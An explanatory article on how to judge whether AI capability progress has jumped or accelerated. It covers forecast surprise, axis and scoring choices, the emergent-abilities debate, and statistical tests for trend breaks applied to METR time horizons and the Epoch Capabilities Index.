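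| Forecast in early 2022 | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| One commenter | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| Prediction market, after the trade | 40% | 1.3 bits |

Christiano and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours, so their reputations are a poor guide to whose forecast to use. An analyst could cite Christiano's forecast to call the gold medal a shock, or the market's to call it expected.

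When a group makes forecasts, the measured surprise also depends on whether a result is compared with the pooled forecast or with a typical member's. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, pooling them gives a distribution about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. A result two standard deviations above the centre of the pooled forecast then has a surprise of about 5.5 bits, compared with about 8.7 bits for a typical expert with the same central estimate.

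The panel may not include the most informed people. Murphy and colleagues report that nearly all of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know more about their own systems, but they also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. A result could therefore surprise the panel even if developers had predicted it.

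Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. AI had reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2024, so a gold a year later would have been much less surprising to someone forecasting from that point than to someone forecasting from 2022. Using the latest forecast before an event makes almost any change look expected, because strong hints often appear in the last few weeks. If the purpose is to judge whether a government had time to act, the forecast should date from when the government would have needed to start.

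Expectations can shift for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large expert surveys a year apart. They also report that rewording a definition can change estimates by 10 to 15 years. A system that arrived a decade before the survey median might therefore be early only under one wording of the question.

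Surprise is a less reliable sign of discontinuity when forecasts are too narrow or too wide. Overconfident forecasters will find ordinary progress shocking. If they also expect too little, almost every release will look discontinuous to them, even when progress is steady. Forecasters who spread their probability over every possible outcome will rarely be very surprised, but ordinary progress should surprise them a little each time because they gave it less probability. Christiano made this point about Yudkowsky, who seemed to him to treat almost any future for AI coding tools as possible.

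Checking a group's earlier forecasts helps with both problems. If its probabilities are reliable, about one result in ten should land above the 90th percentile of its forecasts. If six of the last ten AI results it forecast landed above that level, the next one to do so probably reflects a fault in the forecasts more than a break in progress. The ten results need to be reasonably independent, because one strong model can beat forecasts on many benchmarks at once.

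AI forecasting has a short track record. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check how reliable its methods are. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered its first questions in the summer of 2025, and many of its forecasts concern 2030 or later.

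## How do the axis and the scoring rule change what counts as a jump?

The scale chosen for a trend line or forecast can make an ordinary step look like a jump. Suppose a metric stood at 2, 4, 8 and 16 in four successive years and reached 64 in the fifth. If the earlier trend was exponential, the metric had doubled every year, so going from 16 to 64 should have taken two years. It took one, so the new value is one year ahead. If the earlier trend was linear, the metric had gained 14 points in three years, or about 4.7 a year. At that rate the 48-point rise should have taken about ten years, so the new value is about nine years ahead.

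exponential trend: log₂(64 / 16) − 1 = 1 year ahead

linear trend: (64 − 16) / ((16 − 2) / 3) − 1 ≈ 9.3 years ahead

The exponential trend is better here because it passes through all four earlier values, though real data rarely fit a trend this closely. A straight line from 2 to 16 gives 6.7 and 11.3 for the middle two years, but the actual values were 4 and 8.

Equal distances represent equal differences on an ordinary axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where going from 2 to 4 takes up as much room as going from 16 to 32. A logarithmic axis therefore turns exponential growth into a straight line and makes large jumps look smaller. In the invented series, the last step is six times as tall as the one before it on an ordinary axis (48 points against 8), but only twice as tall on a logarithmic axis (two doublings against one).

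A logarithmic axis also enlarges changes among small values. A benchmark score's rise from 0.5% to 5% looks as large as a rise from 5% to 50%, although the first gain is 4.5 percentage points and the second is 45.

### Percentage scores near 0% and 100%

Percentages have another problem, which is that the same gain in ability moves the score less near either end of the range. The usual correction is to convert scores to log-odds:

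log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The table shows how much a gain of one unit of log-odds changes the percentage score.

| Starting score | Score after a gain of one unit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points |
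| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

Real benchmarks flatten out in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku (ECI 127.5) scored about 0% on FrontierMath, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its ordinary mode (ECI 138.1) scored 5%, and GPT-5 (ECI 150) scored 25%. The two steps are similar in ECI, at 10.6 and 11.9 points, but the second raised the FrontierMath score four times as much. At the other end of the range, GPT-4 had already scored 92% in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later models could therefore gain at most eight points on GSM8K, while scores on a mock mathematics competition rose from 1% for the same GPT-4 model to 87% for GPT-5.

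Switching from percentage points to log-odds can change whether a gain counts as a jump. Measured in percentage points, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was about three months ahead of the trend. In log-odds, the best scores with the Standard harness were −5.29 in March 2026 (0.50%), −0.84 in late July (30.2%) and 0.52 about six weeks later (62.7%). The first gain averaged about 1.1 units a month. At that rate, the second gain, of 1.36 units, would take about five and a half weeks, so Astra was almost exactly on schedule.

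The low starting score makes little difference here. If it had been 0.1% or 1%, Astra would still have been within about two weeks of the trend. A better objection is that the usual reason for using log-odds applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, because the benchmark gives credit for using few actions and its score isn't simply the share of tasks solved.

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences at the extremes. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises a score from 99% to 100%, but it makes the log-odds infinite. One mistake in the answer key can keep even a perfect model at 99%. The correction is most useful for scores that are low or high but not close to 0% or 100%.

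### The same ranking with different jumps

Logarithms and log-odds preserve order, so if one system outscores another before the conversion, it still does afterwards. But many other scales also preserve order, and the same jump can be large on one scale and small on another. The table applies four of these scales to the invented series.

| Scale | Values | Last step compared with the one before |
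|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 | 6 times as large |
| Logarithm, base 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Twice as large |
| Square | 4, 16, 64, 256, 4,096 | 20 times as large |
| Rank | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | The same size |

The original series curves upwards when plotted, its logarithm follows a straight line until the last step, and its rank follows a straight line throughout. If every value in a series is a new record, some order-preserving scale will make the series perfectly straight. A claim about a jump therefore needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of something, such as money, time or successful attacks.

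Some facts don't depend on the scale, such as whether scores rose or fell and how long competitors took to catch up. If nine months pass before another developer's system reaches 64, the first system was nine months ahead of its rivals on all four scales. This lead time is useful for checking claims about a jump, but only in hindsight.

### A straight index and a steep curve

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in nearly straight lines, with a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. The first chart looks like steady improvement and the second like an explosion, but much of the contrast comes from their scales.

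The ECI formula can be rearranged as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

so the index is already a log-odds scale, with a different slope α for each benchmark. METR's method has a similar form. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian use as their point of comparison, the chance p that an AI system completes a task is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β log₂(t)

where a is the system's ability, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, which gives

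50% time horizon = 2^(a/β)

If a/β rises by 2 every year, the horizon quadruples every year. The ECI is something like a measure of ability, while METR's horizon is 2 raised to the power of ability. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

The exponential curve is the better picture if hours of human work are the natural unit of capability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do jobs twice as long might be worth roughly twice as much. But hours give strange results as a measure of capability in general. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. It is much more believable to describe the upgrade as 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4,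 at four minutes, and Opus 4.5.

The time people need for a task also seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Someone who knows a codebase well may fix a bug in it ten times as fast as a competent newcomer, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If human time does grow this way, exponential growth in AI time horizons partly reflects that pattern and doesn't require AI ability to grow exponentially.

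Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports treating METR's chart as a chart of ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, they got a separate estimate of each system's ability. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The time horizons from their own model matched METR's less closely. METR may therefore have measured ability well but expressed it misleadingly in minutes.

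They dispute what a given jump means but not the exponential growth, and their statistical model doesn't use release dates. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes is 1.9 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's original rate. But tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so the systems at those two levels differed unusually little in their chances of success. METR's older suite stops at about 30 hours, and difficulty could rise more slowly or more steeply beyond that.

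Nguyen and Fithian also offer a chart that plots the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour or four hours, against release date, using a log-odds axis. This avoids converting ability into time. Log-odds are less intuitive than hours, but readers can see whether a new system improved on tasks of every length or only on some.

The ECI's equal steps depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI shifts and stretches to fit each benchmark. A different curve could fit about as well but change the gaps between particular models. Without any assumption about the curve's shape, the benchmark scores could be used to rank models but not to measure how far apart they are.

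The mix of benchmarks also affects the size of a jump. Suppose a new model gains 20 points on reasoning tests and 2 on knowledge tests. An average that weights the two equally rises by 11 points, while one with four reasoning tests for every knowledge test rises by 16.4. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. In METR's suite, frontier systems were also moving from very short tasks to longer, multi-step ones. The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but the same change in what was being tested could have affected both, so together they confirm an acceleration less strongly than two unrelated measurements would.

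Some evidence suggests that a single number now summarizes models' benchmark scores less well than it used to. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models. On four benchmarks, that combination accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later models seemed to differ separately in how well they searched for solutions and in how much they could recall.

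The fall is suggestive at best, because the later group had only four models and the earlier one eight. An even earlier group of three models showed a similar split. If the split is real, a jump in one skill has become easier to miss in a single index.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about scales when they tried to explain why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training compute, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of compute and then rises well above chance.

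| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The Word in Context test shows why this mattered for forecasting. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Forecasters could not have told from the earlier flat line near zero that success was close.

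The compute axis is logarithmic, so these thresholds are less abrupt than they look. An ability can appear suddenly as compute increases and still develop gradually over time. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP scored no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) scored much higher. If developers increased compute fivefold a year, they would need more than two years to cross that gap.

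The scoring rule can produce the same effect. A system that gets each of n independent steps right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ. Suppose p rises by 10 percentage points a year on a ten-step task.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
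| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The system makes one fewer mistake every year, so its accuracy per step stays on trend. But its rate of complete success rises by 24.1 points in the last year, after averaging 3.5 points a year until then. That puts the year-five system nearly six years ahead of a linear trend. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because with 100 tasks the systems of the first two years would both probably score zero.

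Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that loss improved even while the smaller models still scored near chance. But they thought the scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. They had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, scores on longer answers improved suddenly as model size increased, but when they counted the changes needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest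 model scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking. The largest model was also 26 times the size of the next largest, so performance could have risen gradually between those two sizes.

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored classification tasks with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice marking, the apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. Multiple-choice marking gives credit only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option, while the Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either multiple-choice marking or a rule that required an exact match.

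Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps by changing the scoring rule. Image-compression networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as they grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the ability to reproduce them suddenly.

This is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all of them did. Their method for finding jumps across BIG-Bench could also miss some. It divides the range of scores by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, below the threshold for emergence. Yet there is a jump from 20% to 90%, and changing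 the axis shrinks it but doesn't remove it. That step is about nine times the average earlier step in points, 4.6 times in log-odds and 2.2 times on a logarithmic scale.

Some jumps in real models also still appear under gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. This contradicts the claim that a continuous metric always shows smooth progress. It also suggests that loss may predict when an ability will appear better than model size does.

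Chance during training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The models fell into separate groups of better and worse performers, even under a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. If a developer trains only one model of each size, an apparent threshold could be partly due to which runs happened to land in the better group.

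*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation inside the models. Simultaneous breaks are harder to blame on one badly chosen metric. However, evidence from small models doesn't establish that frontier systems behave the same way.

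Later evidence indicates that all-or-nothing scoring explains many but not all sudden jumps, probably including most of the early BIG-Bench cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of data, and if there is evidence of an internal mechanism.

### When only complete success matters

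Even when gradual scoring removes a jump, the all-or-nothing score may still matter more. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. Partial credit can also be arbitrary. If the correct sum is 4,812, the answers 4,813 and 9,812 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about a metric's mathematical form and partly about what the metric means for actual mastery of a task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people value. They knew of no research on whether human judgements of ability have similar thresholds.

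Accuracy per step is useful for forecasting, though complete success can be more useful for judging harm. In the ten-step example, a government that tracked only complete success would have seen almost no progress for three years. If it had tracked accuracy per step, it could have predicted the later rise by extending a straight line. But if the task were a cyberattack in which every step had to work, the rise in complete success from 10.7% to 34.9% would matter far more to the victims than the steady gain per step.

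An all-or-nothing score should also reflect how much help the system will have. Suppose a skilled person can repair any one failed step in the attack. The chance of success is then 38% in year four, instead of 10.7%, and 74% in year five, instead of 34.9%. Attackers with that help would succeed more often in year four than attackers without it would in year five.

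## How can a break in the trend be tested when the curve is chosen after the fact?

After settling the metric and the axis, an analyst still has to decide where the earlier trend starts. Changing only that starting point gives three very different rates of progress in the time-horizon data METR published in January 2026.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
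|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Suppose the frontier horizon is 5 hours, and a year later a new model reaches 40 hours, which is three doublings. At the rate since 2019, three doublings take 588 days, so the model is 223 days early. At the rate since 2023, they take 393 days, so it is 28 days early. At the rate since 2024, they take 267 days, so it is 98 days late.

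If progress sped up in 2024, a trend fitted to data since 2019 mixes two periods and understates the current pace. But a trend fitted only to data since 2024 may just reflect a lucky run of models. Short trends are much less reliable. If models come out at regular intervals and scatter equally around the line, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large, because half as many points cover half the distance. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points.

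The January update shows that the shorter trends are sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). Part of this contrast is artificial, because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

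In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At an 89-day doubling time, horizons would have doubled nearly eight times between January 2024 and November 2025, so the correction probably lengthens that doubling time by only a few days. Poleg's chart of METR's results file, with data up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

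### Is the bend worth its extra parameters?

Many people see a bend in METR's chart by eye. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, for example, foxphilip sees one trend up to 2024 and a faster one afterwards, with a doubling time of around 3.5 months. But a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because its two slopes can be equal. The bend is evidence of a break only if it improves the fit by more than it would if the data were a single straight trend plus noise.

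The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts a price on that flexibility:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and k is the number of parameters in the curve. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, its starting level and its slope. A two-piece line whose halves meet has four, because it adds another slope and the breakpoint. With 17 models, the two extra parameters cost 2 × ln(17), or 5.7 points. The bend is then worth including only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 28%.

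Epoch AI ran this comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The slope ratio is 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon starting in October 2024.

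On the ECI, the two-piece line had a BIC of 47.0 and the straight line had 50.4. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought the two lines equally likely should now favour the two-piece line by 5.7 to 1. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction.

A Bayes factor of 5.7 is only moderate evidence, and it is probably too high. The BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI searched 5,000 dates for it. Even if there is no real break, such a search will pick the date where the noise looks most like one. If we counted the breakpoint as three parameters, the two-piece line's BIC would rise to 52.7, and the straight line would have the lower BIC.

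Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new datasets at random from the frontier points, allowing repeats, and the two-piece line had the better BIC in about 80% of them. This is good evidence that the bend doesn't depend on one or two unusual models. The resampling doesn't measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance, because all the new datasets come from points that already contain the bend.

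### Testing a date chosen from the data

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960, is designed for a date that someone picks without looking at the scores, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The analyst fits one line to all the models and calculates its sum of squared residuals, RSS₁. Then they fit one line to the models before the date and another to those after it, and add up the squared residuals from both to get RSS₂. The test statistic is

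F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2) / (RSS₂ / (n − 4))

where 2 is the number of extra parameters and n − 4 is the number of models minus the four parameters in the two lines. A large F means that splitting the data removes a lot of error for each parameter added. With 17 models and no real break, F exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time. The two lines don't have to meet, so the test can detect a level jump as well as a slope change.

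*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a version of this test on a benchmark of research judgement. The AI model being tested proposes machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks.

They scored the runs in two ways. The compute multiplier measures efficiency, so a model that matches the expert's result with half the computing time scores 2. The performance multiplier compares the final results, however much of the allowed computing time each run used.

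Jaffe and Sherburn chose the breakpoint by calculating F at every release date that left at least three models on each side and taking the date with the largest value. With 17 frontier models, that means about a dozen tests. A dozen independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. These tests share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

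The largest F therefore has to exceed a higher threshold than an F calculated at one date. The economist Donald Andrews calculated such thresholds in 1993. For a break in two parameters, with the search leaving out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% threshold in a large sample rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9. But his theory assumes large samples and doesn't cover variables with a trend, so his thresholds are unreliable for 17 AI models plotted against time.

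Jaffe and Sherburn used a bootstrap instead, which estimates the threshold by simulation:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and record the residuals.
2. Create an artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line.
3. Scan the artificial series over all the dates and record its largest F.
4. Repeat this 3,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

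For the compute multiplier, the largest F was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand artificial series produced an F at least that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval for the latter: 1.7 to 5 months).

For the performance multiplier, the largest F came on the same date but was only 7.2. After allowing for the search across dates, the p-value was 0.12, meaning that a series with no break would produce an F at least this large about one time in eight. If Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen that date in advance, the same F would have given a p-value of about 0.008, which most researchers would call strong evidence.

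A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that progress was steady, because a test on 17 models could easily miss a moderate change. The performance and compute multipliers can also grow at different rates without contradicting each other. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose about threefold, from 0.37 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose about 19-fold, from 0.12 to 2.30. If each further hour of computing brings a smaller gain, matching a modestly better result can take many more hours.

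Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan with ECI scores in place of release dates. The compute multiplier still had a break at GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.003. It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. A general acceleration in AI, at least as the ECI measures it, therefore doesn't fully explain the change.

The bootstrap p-values may still be a little too low, because the method treats the models' residuals as independent. Successive models from one developer share methods and data, so several in a row may fall above the trend line for the same reason. Runs like that can look like breaks, and the artificial series would contain too few of them.

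### How precisely can anyone date a break?

The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break itself is clear. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the breakpoint again each time. It fell on GPT-5.2's release date in 48% of the samples and on GPT-5.4's in 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases. When they held the date fixed, the interval for the doubling time after the break narrowed from 1.7–5 months to 2.3–4.8 months. An analyst who searches for the date and then reports the narrower interval understates the uncertainty.

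The estimated breakpoint in METR's time horizons also depends on which models are included. One analyst removed a random fifth of the frontier models, fitted a two-piece line to the rest, and repeated this several thousand times. The middle half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's October 2024 breakpoint for the same measure is outside the range that most of these samples produced.

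A breakpoint in spring 2024 comes months before the most obvious cause, the arrival of reasoning models that September. The breakpoint is probably early because the two pieces of the fitted line have to meet. If scores jump and also start rising faster, a connected line can reach the higher level only by turning upwards before the jump.

We can estimate the size of this effect from a later analysis, in which Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 on the ECI and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

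The reasoning line rose by about 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by about 6. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A fit that forces the lines to meet at the breakpoint would therefore tend to put it too early, and an analyst who relied on that date would look for a cause in the wrong period.

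### Predicting scores the curve hasn't seen

A stricter test of a curve is whether it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way. In the table, y is the capability metric, t is time, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
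| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a single breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

For the ECI, Epoch AI began by fitting every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measuring how badly each one predicted later scores. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error over the following six months, a period Epoch chose in advance. A curve with too many parameters tends to follow the noise and then predict badly, so this method penalises needless flexibility without anyone having to choose the size of the penalty.

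The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, including one that adjusts for how often developers release models, and its main conclusions held in all four.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023, though the ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across the three metrics. It assumes that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved at their own rate, which came out two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The evidence that progress accelerated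 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

Progress on WeirdML V2 had not accelerated, and a single straight line predicted it best. Its tests give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't been training models for such conditions. The benchmark may also have too little early data to show an acceleration, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three metrics that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use them in training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

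Predicting unseen data doesn't remove hindsight entirely, because Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026. In June 2024, nobody outside the laboratories could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because none had been released. The method tests whether a curve fitted to earlier data also predicts later data, but an analyst can still include a type of curve because they know what happened.

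### How quickly would a method detect an acceleration?

These tests look back over several years, but a government would want to know about an acceleration soon after it began. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect one, using artificial data in which they knew the right answer. In one example, capabilities improved at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. They gave the artificial models noisy scores on a random quarter of the available benchmarks.

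The researchers then estimated capabilities from the scores, as they would with real models, and fitted a two-piece line to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold. In the main example, they detected the doubling about three months after it began.

Noise made the biggest difference to the delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

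The three-month figure depends on having plenty of data. The example in the paper has about 60 models a year, far more than any one developer releases, so detecting a change in a single company's progress would probably take longer. A slope ratio like the one Anthropic calculated for its own models is based on fewer systems.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose one period in five really contains an acceleration, and the method catches all of them. With a 38% false-positive rate, only about 40% of its alarms would be real:

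0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.40

At the lowest false-positive rate, 14%, about 64% of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay detection and miss smaller changes.

Their method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in real data, starting in about April 2024, which was just under their threshold of 2. Adding sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Under their rule, the 2024 acceleration would not have triggered an alarm, even though Epoch AI's other tests support it. A fixed threshold gives opposite results for 1.95 and 2.05, although the data are barely precise enough to tell them apart.

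### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

All these tests compare one kind of growth with another. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data were also consistent with progress levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

horizon = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r controls how fast the curve rises, and m is its midpoint, after which growth slows. Their estimate of the midpoint was 6 June 2025, already in the past.

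The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this measure favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error is 16 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes and half a minute for one with a horizon of 5 minutes. After squaring, the larger error counts about 1,000 times as much, so the last few models largely determine which curve has the lower error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

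Early data can't be used to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, because the lower part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. The matching exponential is only 11% higher when the horizon reaches 10% of the ceiling, and twice as high at the midpoint. Even a twofold difference is hard to see in a single measurement. For example, in the data that Epoch AI used, METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 67 to 271 minutes around an estimate of 137.

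Later models count strongly against the single S-curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, in June 2025. METR estimated time horizons of 91 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which came out on either side of that date, so the implied ceiling is roughly 3 to 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fitted data and had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours. That estimate was too uncertain to be decisive, but METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

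Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves, which is harder to test:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

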